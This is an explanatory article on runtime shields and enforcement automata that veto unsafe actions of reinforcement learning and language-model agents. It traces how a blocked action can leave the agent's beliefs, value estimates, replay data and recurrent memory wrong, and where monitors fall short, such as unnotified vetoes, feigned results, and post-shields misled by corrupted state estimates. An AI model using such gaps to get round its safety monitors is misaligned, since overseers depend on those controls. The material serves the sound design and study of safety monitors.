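# What happens to a reinforcement learning agent's internal state when a runtime shield blocks its action

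## What does a shield do, and which of the agent's records can a veto make wrong?

A runtime shield is a monitor between a learning agent and its environment. It checks each action the agent proposes, lets safe actions through, and blocks or replaces unsafe ones. Bloem and colleagues proposed the idea in 2015 for reactive systems, which are programs that respond continually to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied it to agents that learn by trial and error.

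A veto occurs when the shield blocks an action. The proposed action, which the agent's policy chose, then differs from the executed action, which reached the environment. The agent's internal state is everything it carries from one step to the next, such as a belief about where it is, the hidden state of a recurrent network, or a transcript. State consistency means that this internal state and the agent's learning records reflect the executed action. A shield protects the environment from unsafe actions, but it does not by itself ensure state consistency.

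### Reinforcement learning in outline

A reinforcement learning agent learns from a numerical reward that follows each action. Researchers usually describe its world as a Markov decision process (MDP), with a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, and a rule giving the reward for that step. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of future rewards, each weighted by a power of a discount factor γ so that later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives in 15 steps is worth 0.86 now. The action value *Q(s, a)* is the return the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy.

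In a simple example, a robot starts in cell 1 of a five-cell corridor and can move "forward" or "stay". It loses one point per step and gains ten for reaching cell 5. Other vehicles cross at cell 4, so the safety rule requires the robot to stand still in cell 3 for two steps before entering cell 4. When the robot arrives in cell 3, its policy proposes "forward", but the shield executes "stay".

To learn action values, many agents use Q-learning. After each step the agent corrects its estimate by the following rule, which Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, give in its standard form:

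*Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]*

Here *r* is the reward, the maximum is over the actions *a′* available in the next state, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Small learners keep the values in a table, and larger ones train a neural network, the critic, to estimate them. The rule uses the same symbol, *a*, for the action the agent chose and the action that produced *r* and *s′*. This causes no problem as long as they are the same action.

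Agents also store experience for training. In the usual arrangement, which *Experience Replay Optimization* (2019) describes, the agent saves each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and later draws batches from it. Learning from this old data is off-policy, because an earlier version of the policy, or some other behaviour, may have produced it. Q-learning is an off-policy method. On-policy learning uses only fresh data from the current policy, and the agent often holds that data in a short-lived rollout buffer, as *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) explains.

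### Where the shield sits

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. In pre-shielding, or action masking, the shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions and the agent picks from the list. In post-shielding the agent picks freely and the shield checks the choice afterwards. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, express both through a risk function. They define *risk(s, a)* as the probability of eventually breaking the safety rule after action *a* in state *s*, assuming the safest possible behaviour from then on, and the designer sets a threshold δ:

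- pre-shield(*s*) = all actions *a* with *risk(s, a)* ≤ δ
- post-shield(*s, a*) = *a* if *risk(s, a)* ≤ δ, and *f(s, a)* otherwise

The designer also picks the fallback *f*. It may be a fixed action (such as braking, doing nothing, or "stay" in the corridor), the least risky action available, or the safe action with the highest Q-value. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the action space normally includes doing nothing, most often as a vector of zeros. So even when the shield simply refuses the agent's action, there is still an executed action that the agent could record.

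Krasowski and colleagues sort the corrections into masking, replacement and projection. Masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. If the actions form a finite list, it sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and rescales the others so that they sum to one. Replacement swaps an unsafe proposal for a safe action that need not resemble it, either a random safe action or the output of a failsafe controller. Projection executes the safe action nearest to the proposal by some measure of distance. If a robot proposes to drive at 2 metres per second where the safe limit is 1.2, projection executes 1.2, while a failsafe controller might stop the robot. There is no useful measure of distance between actions such as "forward" and "stay", so the corridor shield uses replacement.

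Projection is common in robotics, where actions are continuous commands. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) applies it to a four-legged robot whose policy proposes forward, sideways and turning speeds. The filter checks whether the robot could still brake to a stop without a collision. It uses 120 laser rays and 20 future instants, which gives 2,400 clearance conditions for each command. If the command fails, the filter makes the smallest correction that satisfies the combined test.

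Masking over a finite list of actions avoids most of the bookkeeping problem, because the agent never proposes an action that fails to run. Masking over continuous actions does not avoid it. The version that Krasowski and colleagues propose maps the agent's whole range of actions into the safe range, so the command that runs generally differs from the one the policy produced. Masking also needs a learning algorithm that accepts a mask, whereas a post-shield works with any algorithm. When Krasowski and colleagues tested shields on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, replacement, a form of post-shielding, did best on average over five learning algorithms.

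Designers build a shield from a safety specification and a model of the environment. The specification, often a formula in temporal logic, states what must never happen. The model can leave out everything irrelevant to safety, so it is usually much smaller than the environment. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual next step, which is to combine the two into a game between the agent and a hostile environment. An algorithm starts from the unsafe states and works backwards, marking every state from which the environment could force a violation. The shield then allows only actions that keep the agent in unmarked states. Where an absolute guarantee is impractical, the designer computes probabilities and sets a threshold, as in the formulas above.

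Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the result with a water tank. The tank holds 100 litres, an open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and whoever switches the valve must leave it in its new position for at least three seconds. Their shield forbids opening the valve once the level is above 93 litres, well before any overflow, because the valve could not close again in time. To enforce the rule the shield has to keep track of when the valve last switched. A shield is in general an automaton with a state of its own, and in the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues that state advances with the action the shield outputs. After a veto, then, the shield's own bookkeeping already follows the executed action. (Formal enforcement theory has a related device, the edit automaton, which suppresses some actions and inserts others.)

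### One time step, in order

With a post-shield in place, a single step in the corridor runs as follows.

1. The agent observes its situation: cell 3. Many agents also feed their previous action back in as part of the observation, so an error from the last step can enter here. Cinun and Hu give their policy both the previous proposed command and the previous executed one.

2. The policy proposes "forward". Some agents write the proposal down at once. On-policy algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) save the probability that the policy assigned to the action, because the later update needs it. An agent with a memory may go further. Murphy splits the memory update into a prediction, which takes the current internal state and the chosen action, and a correction, which takes the next observation. The prediction can run before anything has happened in the environment.

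3. The shield gives its verdict, a veto. Nothing in the basic design obliges it to tell the agent. Alshiekh and colleagues note that an agent behind a post-shield need not even know the shield exists, and Pranger and Könighofer build theirs as a transparent filter around the environment.

4. The environment executes "stay". The robot remains in cell 3, and the shield's count of steps at a standstill goes from zero to one.

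5. The reward and the next observation arrive: minus one point, and cell 3 again. Both are true consequences of "stay".

6. The agent updates. It completes its memory, stores a transition and adjusts its action values. In the loop that Alshiekh and colleagues describe, the agent receives the executed action together with the reward, and can file the outcome under "stay". An ordinary training loop around a transparent filter has only its own variable for the action, and that variable still holds "forward".

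The agent can therefore record its proposal at step 2, before the verdict, or at step 6, after it. An agent that records at step 2 must revise the record after a veto. The problem is easier to fix at step 6, because the agent only needs to receive the executed action before it writes.

### The four records at risk

Of these records, the agent's memory is the one a veto affects most immediately. Suppose the corridor cells look alike and the robot's sensor reports only whether it has reached the end. The robot must then work out its position from its past moves. Two executed "forwards" took it from cell 1 to cell 3. If the shield blocks a third but the robot records it as executed, its memory places it in cell 4 while it is still in cell 3. In Murphy's scheme, the next observation should correct the prediction, but here it can't, because cells 3 and 4 look the same.

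Value estimates can go wrong even when the robot sees its cell number perfectly. If the shield replaces "forward" with "stay" in cell 3 but the agent applies the Q-learning rule with *a* = "forward", the estimate for moving forward shifts towards the value of staying there. The estimate for "stay" isn't updated, even though the robot stayed. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, warns that a post-shield can break the link between an action and its reward in this way, and recommends tying the reward to the shield's action. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains the critic on the executed action.

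The estimate for "forward" is correct, however, if the shield counts as part of the world. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) takes this view in its "filtered MDP", where every action passes through the shield before it takes effect. In that world, proposing "forward" on arrival in cell 3 leaves the robot where it is. The estimate is therefore accurate for proposing "forward" while the shield is running, but not for actually moving forward. *RECREG* (2026) attributes this approach to an earlier method, Recovery RL, and uses a different update rule because it finds the approach insufficient. Which action to update depends on the learning algorithm as well as the shield.

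The stored training data contain the same ambiguity, and it can last longer there. The transition (cell 3, "forward", −1, cell 3) pairs a true outcome with an action that never ran. An on-policy agent soon discards this transition, but an off-policy agent may draw it from the replay buffer repeatedly, long after the veto. One remedy is to store both the proposed and the executed command in each entry and train the critic on the executed one, as *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does. Some agents also learn a model of the environment from their experience and use it for planning. A transition recorded under "forward" would train such a model to predict that driving forward from cell 3 leaves the robot where it is. Jin and colleagues, whose agent plans with a model of this kind, record each outcome under the action that the shield let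 through.

The last record is the agent's knowledge of the shield's own state, which is easy to overlook because it describes the shield rather than the world. In the corridor, the shield counts steps at a standstill. If the robot proposes "forward" three times in cell 3, the shield vetoes the first two proposals and passes the third. An agent that observes only its cell number sees the same action fail twice in the same state and then work, for no visible reason. The agent could try to keep the count itself, but if it counts from its proposals, it gets zero steps of waiting when the shield has counted two, because it never proposed waiting.

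Alshiekh and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the learner sees the shield's state as well as the environment's. Shield and environment then form one larger MDP, and any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs converges on this one, provided the shield's way of picking substitutes does not change over time. The safety guarantee holds without these assumptions, and they list as an advantage of post-shielding that it also works for a finished policy that sees only the environment. For an agent with that limited view, however, the argument that it will learn the best behaviour no longer applies. The learner can do without the shield's state only if the shield reduces to a single state, which happens when the current state of the environment alone determines which actions are safe. A rule that the robot must never enter cell 4 would meet that condition if the robot can see its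 position, but the two-step wait does not.

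## How do formal models of enforcement represent a suppressed action?

Shields are a form of what computer security calls runtime enforcement, in which a monitor sits between an untrusted program and the system that executes the program's actions. The program corresponds to the agent. The standard models represent a suppressed action as one that appears in the monitor's input but not in its output. They track the input and output sequences and the monitor's state. Most have no symbol for the program's internal state, so they cannot represent whether the program has a correct record of which actions ran.

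### From halting a program to editing its actions

These models represent an execution as a sequence of actions, such as "open, read, close", and a rule sorts executions into valid and invalid ones. Security researchers call this rule a policy, but it is different from the policy a learning agent uses to choose its actions. In 2000, Fred Schneider gave the first systematic account of what monitors can enforce. His monitor reads the program's actions one at a time and halts the program just before an action that would break the rule.

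Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which are rules whose violation no later action can repair. "Never read the password file" is one, but "close every file you open" is not, because an execution that has left a file open can still satisfy the rule by closing it later.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, recast Schneider's monitor as a machine that transforms sequences of actions, and added three more. Each machine has a set of states, a starting state and a function δ that gives the next state when it reads action *a* in state *q*.

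- A truncation automaton, which corresponds to Schneider's monitor, emits each action for which δ has a value and halts the program at the first action for which it has none.
- A suppression automaton has a second function, ω, which marks actions with a plus or a minus. It emits the plus actions and drops the minus actions, and the program keeps running either way.
- An insertion automaton cannot drop single actions. It has a function γ that supplies extra actions to emit before it deals with the current one.
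- An edit automaton has all three functions, so it can halt, drop and insert.

Ligatti and colleagues write a step of any of these machines as a move from (σ, *q*) to (σ′, *q′*), during which the monitor emits a sequence τ. Here σ is the sequence of actions the program has yet to perform. When the monitor drops the first action of σ, the rest of σ stays the same. A real program might do something else after an action fails, but the model has no link from the monitor's output to the program's next action. The theorems hold for every σ, so they cover whatever the program does next without describing how a suppression influences it.

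A monitor's state can record a suppressed action. After suppressing action *a* in state *q*, the automaton moves to δ(*a*, *q*), which may differ from *q*. A monitor could use this to count refused login attempts, for example. In Alshiekh and colleagues' shield, the state instead advances with the action the shield outputs.

Later papers often use a more compact definition. Riganelli, Micucci and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying Policy Enforcers*, define an edit automaton as a tuple ⟨Σ, *Q*, *q*₀, δ⟩, where Σ is now the set of actions, *Q* the set of states and *q*₀ the starting state. The transition function does all the work:

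*δ : Q × Σ → Q × Σ\**

It takes a state and a proposed action, and returns a new state and a finite sequence of actions to emit. Σ\* is the set of all such sequences, including the empty sequence ε. Four kinds of verdict fit this one form:

- δ(*q*, *a*) = (*q′*, *a*) lets the action through.
- δ(*q*, *a*) = (*q′*, ε) suppresses it.
- δ(*q*, *a*) = (*q′*, *b*) replaces it with *b*.
- δ(*q*, *a*) = (*q′*, *b*; *a*) inserts *b* before it.

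A post-shield is the special case in which the emitted sequence always contains exactly one action. When the robot in the corridor arrives in cell 3 and proposes "forward", the shield's transition is δ(0 steps waited, forward) = (1 step waited, stay). *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) describes shields as transducers that replace actions. An algorithm derives a shield from its specification, but *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) points out that the edit-automaton approach burdens the designer with writing the monitor directly.

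Insertion creates the opposite mismatch to suppression, because an action runs that the program never proposed. Riganelli and colleagues describe a monitor for Android apps that releases the microphone when the user pauses an app and gives it back when the app resumes. If a second monitor with higher priority stops the first from giving it back, the app may fail when it resumes, because its code relies on a microphone it no longer has.

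A monitor's record of the state can likewise become outdated when another monitor acts. In another example from Riganelli and colleagues, one monitor releases the media player when an app stops, and a second stops the player if the app left it running. If the first acts before the second, the second still records the player as running and issues a "stop", which causes an error because the player has already been released. Riganelli and colleagues check for such conflicts before deployment by modelling the monitors, the app and its resources together.

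### Soundness and transparency

A monitor that emits nothing at all would never break a safety rule, so a definition of enforcement has to demand more than valid output. Ligatti and colleagues set two conditions:

- Soundness: everything the monitor emits obeys the rule.
- Transparency: if the program's own execution already obeys the rule, the monitor preserves its meaning.

How much a monitor can enforce depends on how strictly one reads "preserves its meaning". The strict reading, called precise enforcement, requires the monitor to pass each action of a valid execution before it processes the next one. The looser reading, effective enforcement, only requires the final output to be equivalent to the input. For instance, closing a file twice may count as equivalent to closing it once.

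Under precise enforcement, the four automata enforce exactly the same rules (the safety properties) despite their different powers, provided the program may produce any sequence. This is because a monitor that alters a sequence the program could still repair has already departed from the program's output, and it cannot undo the change if the program then repairs the sequence itself.

The machines differ in which rules they can effectively enforce. Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can effectively enforce any rule about finite executions, provided a computer can check whether an execution obeys it. Such an automaton suppresses every action until the sequence so far is valid, then emits everything it held back. If the execution never becomes valid again, the output is its longest valid beginning.

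The looser reading suits a program that doesn't need a result after each action. Ligatti and colleagues recommend precise enforcement where delay would change the program's meaning, as in interactive applications that wait for an action to return a value. A reinforcement learning agent is like these applications because it waits for a reward and an observation at every step.

Soundness requires only that a monitor's output be valid, and transparency does not apply to an execution that breaks the rule. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* recounts an objection from Nataliia Bielova and her co-authors that these two conditions do not limit how far a monitor may change an invalid execution. For example, a monitor that vetoes an unsafe action could drop that action alone, or drop everything after it as well, and satisfy both conditions in either case.

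### A payment held back

Under the rule "every pay is followed by a confirm", a shopping program might propose browse, pay, browse, confirm. The edit automaton that suppresses actions until the sequence is valid runs as follows.

| Step | Proposed action | Monitor emits | Output so far | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | browse | browse | browse | nothing |
| 2 | pay | nothing | browse | pay |
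| 3 | browse | nothing | browse | pay, browse |
| 4 | confirm | pay, browse, confirm | browse, pay, browse, confirm | nothing |

At step 2 the sequence "browse, pay" is invalid but repairable, so the monitor holds back the payment without halting the program. At step 3 it also holds back a harmless "browse", because releasing it early would change the order of the actions. At step 4 the whole sequence becomes valid, and the monitor sends the actions it held back. The final output equals the input, so the run satisfies soundness and transparency.

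Between steps 2 and 4, however, the program may act as if it had paid, although the monitor has not released the payment. It might subtract the price from its record of the balance and mark the invoice as settled. These records become correct if "confirm" arrives. Otherwise they stay wrong, while the output remains "browse", which is valid. Enforcement still meets both conditions, because the output is valid and transparency requires nothing when the program's own sequence is invalid.

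Ligatti and colleagues give a related example of a market in which a customer takes apples and pays for them. They treat "take, pay" and "pay, take" as equivalent. If the customer pays first, the monitor withholds the payment but lets other actions, such as browsing, through. Once the customer takes the apples, the monitor emits "take, pay" together. This avoids delaying harmless actions, but until the customer takes the apples, the program records a payment that the seller has not received.

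The general construction shows where the missing information is. In the proof that Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, give, the monitor's state is a pair (*o*, *s*). The first part, *o*, is the output so far, and *s* is the end of the input that the monitor is still suppressing. Both start empty. For each new action *a*, the monitor tests the sequence *o*; *s*; *a*:

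- If the sequence is valid, the monitor emits *s*; *a* and its state becomes (*o*; *s*; *a*, ε).
- If it is invalid but several valid continuations remain, the monitor emits nothing and its state becomes (*o*, *s*; *a*).

When at most one valid continuation remains, the monitor can output that continuation itself or abort. Otherwise, the program's proposals so far always equal *o* followed by *s*, so *s* contains exactly the actions that the program has proposed but that have not run. At step 3 above, *s* is "pay, browse". A program with access to *s* could keep accurate records, but no transition passes *s* to the program.

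The construction also needs unbounded memory, because the program can propose any number of actions before it confirms. Real monitors have finite memory, and *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) cites a proof that edit automata with finitely many states can enforce only some regular properties, the rules that a finite-state machine can check.

In a later paper, which Khoury and Hallé quote, Ligatti and his co-authors treat "suppressed" and "feigned" as the same thing and give a case where feigning fails. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email and wait for the program to receive the reply before deciding whether to send it, because no reply will come until the email has gone out. The payment example works only if the program needs nothing back from the seller before it confirms.

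### When the monitor controls only some actions

David Basin and his co-authors dealt with part of this problem by separating actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Khoury and Hallé extended the division to four types of action.

| Type of action | Can the monitor suppress it? | Can the monitor insert it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | yes | yes | opening a file |
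| Suppressible | yes | no | sending an email |
| Insertable | no | yes | a delay before a request |
| Observable | no | no | an internal system computation |

To hold an action back and release it later, the monitor must be able to suppress the action and then insert it. So the method in the payment example works only if every action that leaves the sequence temporarily invalid, including "pay" and the second "browse", is controllable.

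If "pay" is suppressible but not insertable, perhaps because only the program holds the password, the monitor can refuse the payment but cannot make it later. If "browse" is only observable, the monitor cannot stop it from running at step 3, so a delayed payment can only come after it. The output is then browse, browse, pay, confirm, which differs from the program's own sequence. Until the monitor makes the payment, the program's record has a payment followed by browsing, but only the browsing has happened outside the monitor.

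Khoury and Hallé prove that giving a monitor more control over an action never shrinks the set of rules it can enforce. A monitor that can only observe can enforce only the rule that permits everything. If every action is suppressible but none is insertable, exact transparency limits the monitor to safety properties, as in Schneider's result. If every action is controllable, the enforceable rules are those that Ligatti and his co-authors found for executions of any length. Apart from a special case, these are the "infinite renewal" properties, which include the payment rule. Under such a property, an infinite execution is valid exactly when it passes through valid points infinitely often.

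Khoury and Hallé also test what happens if transparency allows the monitor to delete any suppressible action, even from a valid execution. Every rule that accepts the empty sequence then becomes enforceable, because the monitor can delete everything. They conclude that a practical definition should require the monitor to remove only the actions that break the rule. That would limit the number of vetoes, but the program would still not be notified of them.

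### Monitors that must return a result

Ligatti and Reddy (2010), in *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*, introduced a model in which the program gets a result back even when its action is suppressed. In slides on the work, they argue that edit automata unrealistically assume the monitor can always read another action after suppressing one. Their counterexample is a program that reads an input and then prints it. The program cannot print until the read returns a value, so it falls outside the edit-automaton model.

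Their mandatory-results automaton (MRA) handles traffic in both directions. Actions pass from the program through the monitor to the system, results come back the same way, and the program waits after each action until the monitor returns a result. An execution therefore contains four kinds of event: an action or a result entering the monitor (marked *i* for input), and an action or a result leaving it (marked *o* for output). The automaton is a tuple (*E*, *Q*, *q*₀, ∂), where *E* is the set of events and the transition function has the form

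*∂ : Q × E → Q × E*

For each event that enters, exactly one event leaves. It may be an action for the system or a result for the program.

One of their examples is a monitor that asks the user before a program shuts the computer down. If the user agrees, the execution is

*shutdownᵢ ; popupConfirmₒ ; OKᵢ ; shutdownₒ*

If the user cancels, it is

*shutdownᵢ ; popupConfirmₒ ; cancelᵢ ; nullₒ*

In the second execution, the suppressed action appears as an input event, "shutdown", with no matching output, and the program receives the result "null". Whether the program can tell that the shutdown did not happen depends on what a successful call normally returns, which might also be "null".

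A mandatory result need not be truthful. In the other main example, the program asks for a list of files and the system returns two names. The monitor deletes the hidden file from the list before passing it on, so that the program receives incomplete information.

Rules in this model cover all four kinds of event, so a designer could write a rule about what the program learns. For a blocked payment, the rule could permit the execution "payᵢ ; refusedₒ" and forbid "payᵢ ; paidₒ". A monitor can then help enforce state consistency, although consistency still depends on whether the program uses the result to correct its records. The model also needs no separate transparency condition, because a rule can specify which inputs the monitor must pass on unchanged.

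Under an MRA, the program in the payment example proposes "pay" and waits. The monitor can send the payment, return a refusal, or invent a receipt so that the program continues and perhaps confirms the payment. The edit automaton left this pretence implicit, but here the monitor has to produce a convincing receipt. Ligatti and Reddy consider it normally unrealistic to postpone decisions without limit, and they rank MRAs as more powerful than truncation automata but less powerful than edit automata. *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model* (Reddy, 2009) shows that monitors of this kind enforce all safety properties and some non-safety properties. Dolzhenko, Ligatti and Reddy (2015) returned to the model in *Modeling runtime enforcement with mandatory results automata*.

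### Gates over irreversible actions

A monitor for a language-model agent often has to decide about irreversible actions, such as sending money. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) models this case with a gate, which it places in the same lineage as shields. The gate receives a proposed action and returns "allow", "block" or "substitute *a′*" before anything runs. A block commits a no-op, written ⊥, which has no external effect. The gate bases its decision on the proposal, some judgements about it, and the history of actions that took effect. Blocked proposals leave no trace in that history.

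One of Ray's example rules caps how much an assistant may transfer to any one recipient in a day. Suppose the cap is 100 and the assistant proposes transfers of 60, 50 and 40 to the same person. The gate allows the first, blocks the second because it would bring the total to 110, and allows the third because it brings the total to exactly 100. The gate counts only executed transfers. An agent that counted its proposals would have reached 110 after the second and might wrongly treat the third as forbidden.

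Theorem 1 identifies the rules that such a gate can enforce when its judgements are always correct. The gate must be sound and meet a strict form of transparency, under which it may not block, alter or delay any action in a valid execution. It can then enforce a rule if and only if the rule is a safety property and the gate's type of automaton (a finite-state machine with some storage cells and counters) can recognise which partial executions are still good.

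One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs the recogniser and blocks any action that would put the recogniser in a bad state. For the other direction, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some infinite execution breaks the rule even though each of its finite beginnings could still continue into a valid execution. At each step, the actions so far and the proposed one form the beginning of some valid execution, so transparency requires the gate to allow the proposed action. The gate therefore allows the entire invalid execution, which contradicts soundness. Ray shows that a gate that makes random choices fails in the same way.

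Proposition 1 uses the payment rule to show that gates enforce strictly fewer rules than edit automata. When the program proposes "pay", the gate must allow or block it at once. If it blocks the payment, it prevents the valid execution "pay, confirm". If it allows the payment and no "confirm" follows, the execution breaks the rule and the money has already been sent. Substituting another action doesn't help, because a different action would break transparency and an equivalent one would still be a payment. An edit automaton can enforce the rule only because its model lets it hold the payment and send it later. Ray therefore attributes the difference to irreversibility rather than to a defect in gates.

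The weaker machine has an advantage for state consistency that the comparison of rules does not capture. Because a gate's decision is final, the monitor could immediately report whether the action ran. At step 2 of the edit automaton's run, the monitor could truthfully report only that the payment is pending, and the program would need a way to record that.

### The program's state after a suppression

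These theories judge enforcement mainly by the actions the monitor outputs. Ligatti and colleagues write that enforcement can fail when the rule depends on facts hidden from the monitor, when the monitor cannot manipulate or observe some action, or when the program corrupts the monitor. They do not list the case where a program continues from a false record of its own actions, because that is not a failure in their model.

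Ray's model deletes every no-op from the execution before applying the rule, so three blocked payments followed by an email look the same as the email alone. He acknowledges that Theorem 1 therefore leaves out a block's delay, its visibility to the agent, memory updates and retries. These omissions don't affect the theorem's guarantee that the output will be safe whatever the agent proposes, but they matter for any question about what the agent will do next.

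Ray uses a second model for such questions. Its state includes the environment, the agent's memory, the state of the rule and a marker for whether anything unsafe has happened. The next state may depend on whether the gate allowed or blocked the action, so a block can change the agent's memory, which can then change the actions it proposes later.

The number of harmless actions a gate must block can depend on how the agent responds to a block. In a small example, two agents each make two proposals, and the first is unsafe with probability *q*. If the gate allows the first proposal, the second is always safe. If the gate blocks it, agent A's second proposal is safe, but agent B's is unsafe with probability *p*. The gate's judge gives every proposal the same score, so the gate can avoid all risk only by blocking whenever an unsafe proposal is possible. It must therefore block agent A once and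 agent B twice. The expected number of harmless actions blocked is 1 − *q* for A and (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*) for B. If both probabilities are one half, these are 0.5 and 1.

Without a gate, the two agents behave identically, so no amount of data from ungated runs can distinguish them, even with the judge's scores. Ray reran a language-model agent with gates in place and confirmed that blocking can change its later proposals. His second model can represent such effects, but whoever applies it must specify how a block changes the agent's memory and what the agent proposes from that memory.

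## What goes wrong in the agent's memory when it records an action that never ran?

An agent needs a memory when its current observation leaves out something that matters. Researchers model this case as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state *s* but receives an observation *o* with probability *O(o | s)*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) defines the agent's belief as a function of its whole history of observations and actions. This definition assumes that every action in the history was executed. If the history includes an action that the shield blocked, the belief can be wrong even when every observation is correct.

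### The belief update

The agent does not have to store the whole history, because it can revise its belief one step at a time. If *b* is the old belief, *a* the action and *o* the next observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief *b′*:

*b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)*

The sum is the prediction in Murphy's two-part scheme, and *O(o | s′)* is the correction. The symbol ∝ means the agent rescales the results to add up to one. The action enters only through *P(s′ | s, a)*, the probability of moving from *s* to *s′*, so *a* must be the executed action.

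The corridor example uses invented numbers to illustrate the size of the error. Suppose the robot knows it is in cell 3. "Forward" moves it one cell with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it in place, while "stay" always keeps it in place. A sensor reports whether the robot is in cell 3 or cell 4 and is correct with probability 0.8. The robot proposes "forward", the shield executes "stay", and the sensor reads "3".

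| | Robot records "stay" | Robot records "forward" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for cell 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Prediction for cell 4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Cell 3, weighted by the reading | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| Cell 4, weighted by the reading | 0 × 0.2 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| New belief in cell 3 | 1 | 0.31 |
| New belief in cell 4 | 0 | 0.69 |

The robot is in cell 3 and the sensor has correctly read "3", but the robot's belief still assigns a probability of 0.69 to cell 4. The reading lowered this from the 0.9 given by the prediction alone. One time in five, the sensor would wrongly read "4", and the probability of cell 4 would then rise to 0.97.

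### When later observations repair the error

Suppose the robot now stands still and records that correctly. Each further reading of "3" divides the odds on cell 4 by four, so three such readings lower the probability of cell 4 from 0.69 to 0.36, then 0.12, then 0.03. Some readings will be wrong, but on average cell 3 becomes the more likely cell again about three readings after the veto. With a sensor that is right 60% of the time, the average is 30 readings. A sensor that is right half the time gives no information about which of the two cells the robot is in, so the error remains.

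Repeated vetoes can also keep correct sensor readings from repairing the belief. Suppose the robot can rule out cell 5 because it would notice if it got there. It proposes "forward" a second time, the shield vetoes it again, and the sensor again reads "3". The belief in cell 4 rises to 0.74, whereas the same reading would have lowered it to 0.36 if the robot had recorded a "stay". If this went on indefinitely, the belief in cell 4 would settle at 0.75 even though every reading was correct, because each recorded "forward" that never ran cancels the evidence from the next reading.

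If the robot's model treats "forward" as certain to succeed, sensor readings alone can't correct the error. The prediction gives cell 3 a probability of zero, and the update multiplies by that zero, so the probability stays at zero. The robot can recover only if a later action in its model leads back to its true position.

The same thing can happen to simpler memories. Carr and colleagues often cannot assume that the agent knows the probabilities, so they track the belief support, the set of states the environment could be in. Updating it only requires knowing which transitions are possible. In the corridor, a phantom "forward" that might have failed turns the set {3} into {3, 4}, which still contains the true state, but if the move could not have failed, the set becomes {4}, which does not.

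Carr and colleagues' shield uses the belief support to decide which actions to allow. It allows an action only if the agent can stay safe from every belief support that could follow. It restricts the agent's choice in advance, so no vetoed proposals enter the history. If a designer instead used a post-shield and updated the state estimate from the agent's proposals, the memory error could lead the shield to allow an unsafe action. If the estimate were {4} while the robot was still in cell 3, the shield would treat "forward" as a safe move to cell 5 and let the robot drive into cell 4 before its two-step wait was over.

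When an action takes effect only after a delay, the agent may get no evidence for a long time that its record is wrong. For example, a warehouse robot might order a part that takes an hour to arrive. If the shield blocks the order but the robot records it as placed, the missing delivery won't reveal the error until the hour is up, and the robot may plan that whole hour around a part that is not coming.

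### Memories that a network learns

Many agents have no explicit model of the environment and learn what to remember. A recurrent neural network does this by computing a hidden state at each step from the previous hidden state and the new observation. Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning*, study how to add the previous action to this computation. The usual way is additive:

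*sₜ = σ(Wˣxₜ + Wᵃaₜ₋₁ + b)*

Here *sₜ* is the hidden state, *xₜ* joins the current observation to the previous hidden state, and *aₜ₋₁* is the previous action. The matrices *Wˣ* and *Wᵃ* and the vector *b* are learned, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. In the multiplicative version, each action has its own weight matrix, which the network applies to *xₜ*. If *aₜ₋₁* is an action the shield blocked, the additive network adds the wrong term and the multiplicative network applies the wrong matrix.

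How much a network depends on the action input varies with the task. Schlegel and colleagues first tested the input in a T-shaped maze, where a sign at the start shows which way to turn at the end of a long corridor. The agent has to remember the sign, and its moves along the corridor do not change what the sign meant. Networks with and without the action input had similar median success over 50 runs, and a gated recurrent network without it was the most consistent.

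In a modified version of the maze, the agent had to turn and face a wall to see what was on it, so the meaning of an observation depended on how the agent had turned. Over 100 runs of 300,000 steps each, the networks without the action input and the additive networks failed to learn the task, while the multiplicative networks did best. Withholding past actions from a network prevents it from recording one that never ran, but in a task like this it also prevents the network from keeping track of the agent's orientation.

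In a third task, Ring World, the agent moves around a ring of ten positions, only one of which looks different from the rest, and has to keep track of how far it has moved from that position. If a shield blocked one step and the network recorded it anyway, the agent's count would be off by one until it next reached the distinctive position. Schlegel and colleagues also store the hidden state with each transition in the replay buffer and use it as the starting point for later training. In a shielded agent built this way, a wrong memory could therefore outlast the episode that produced it.

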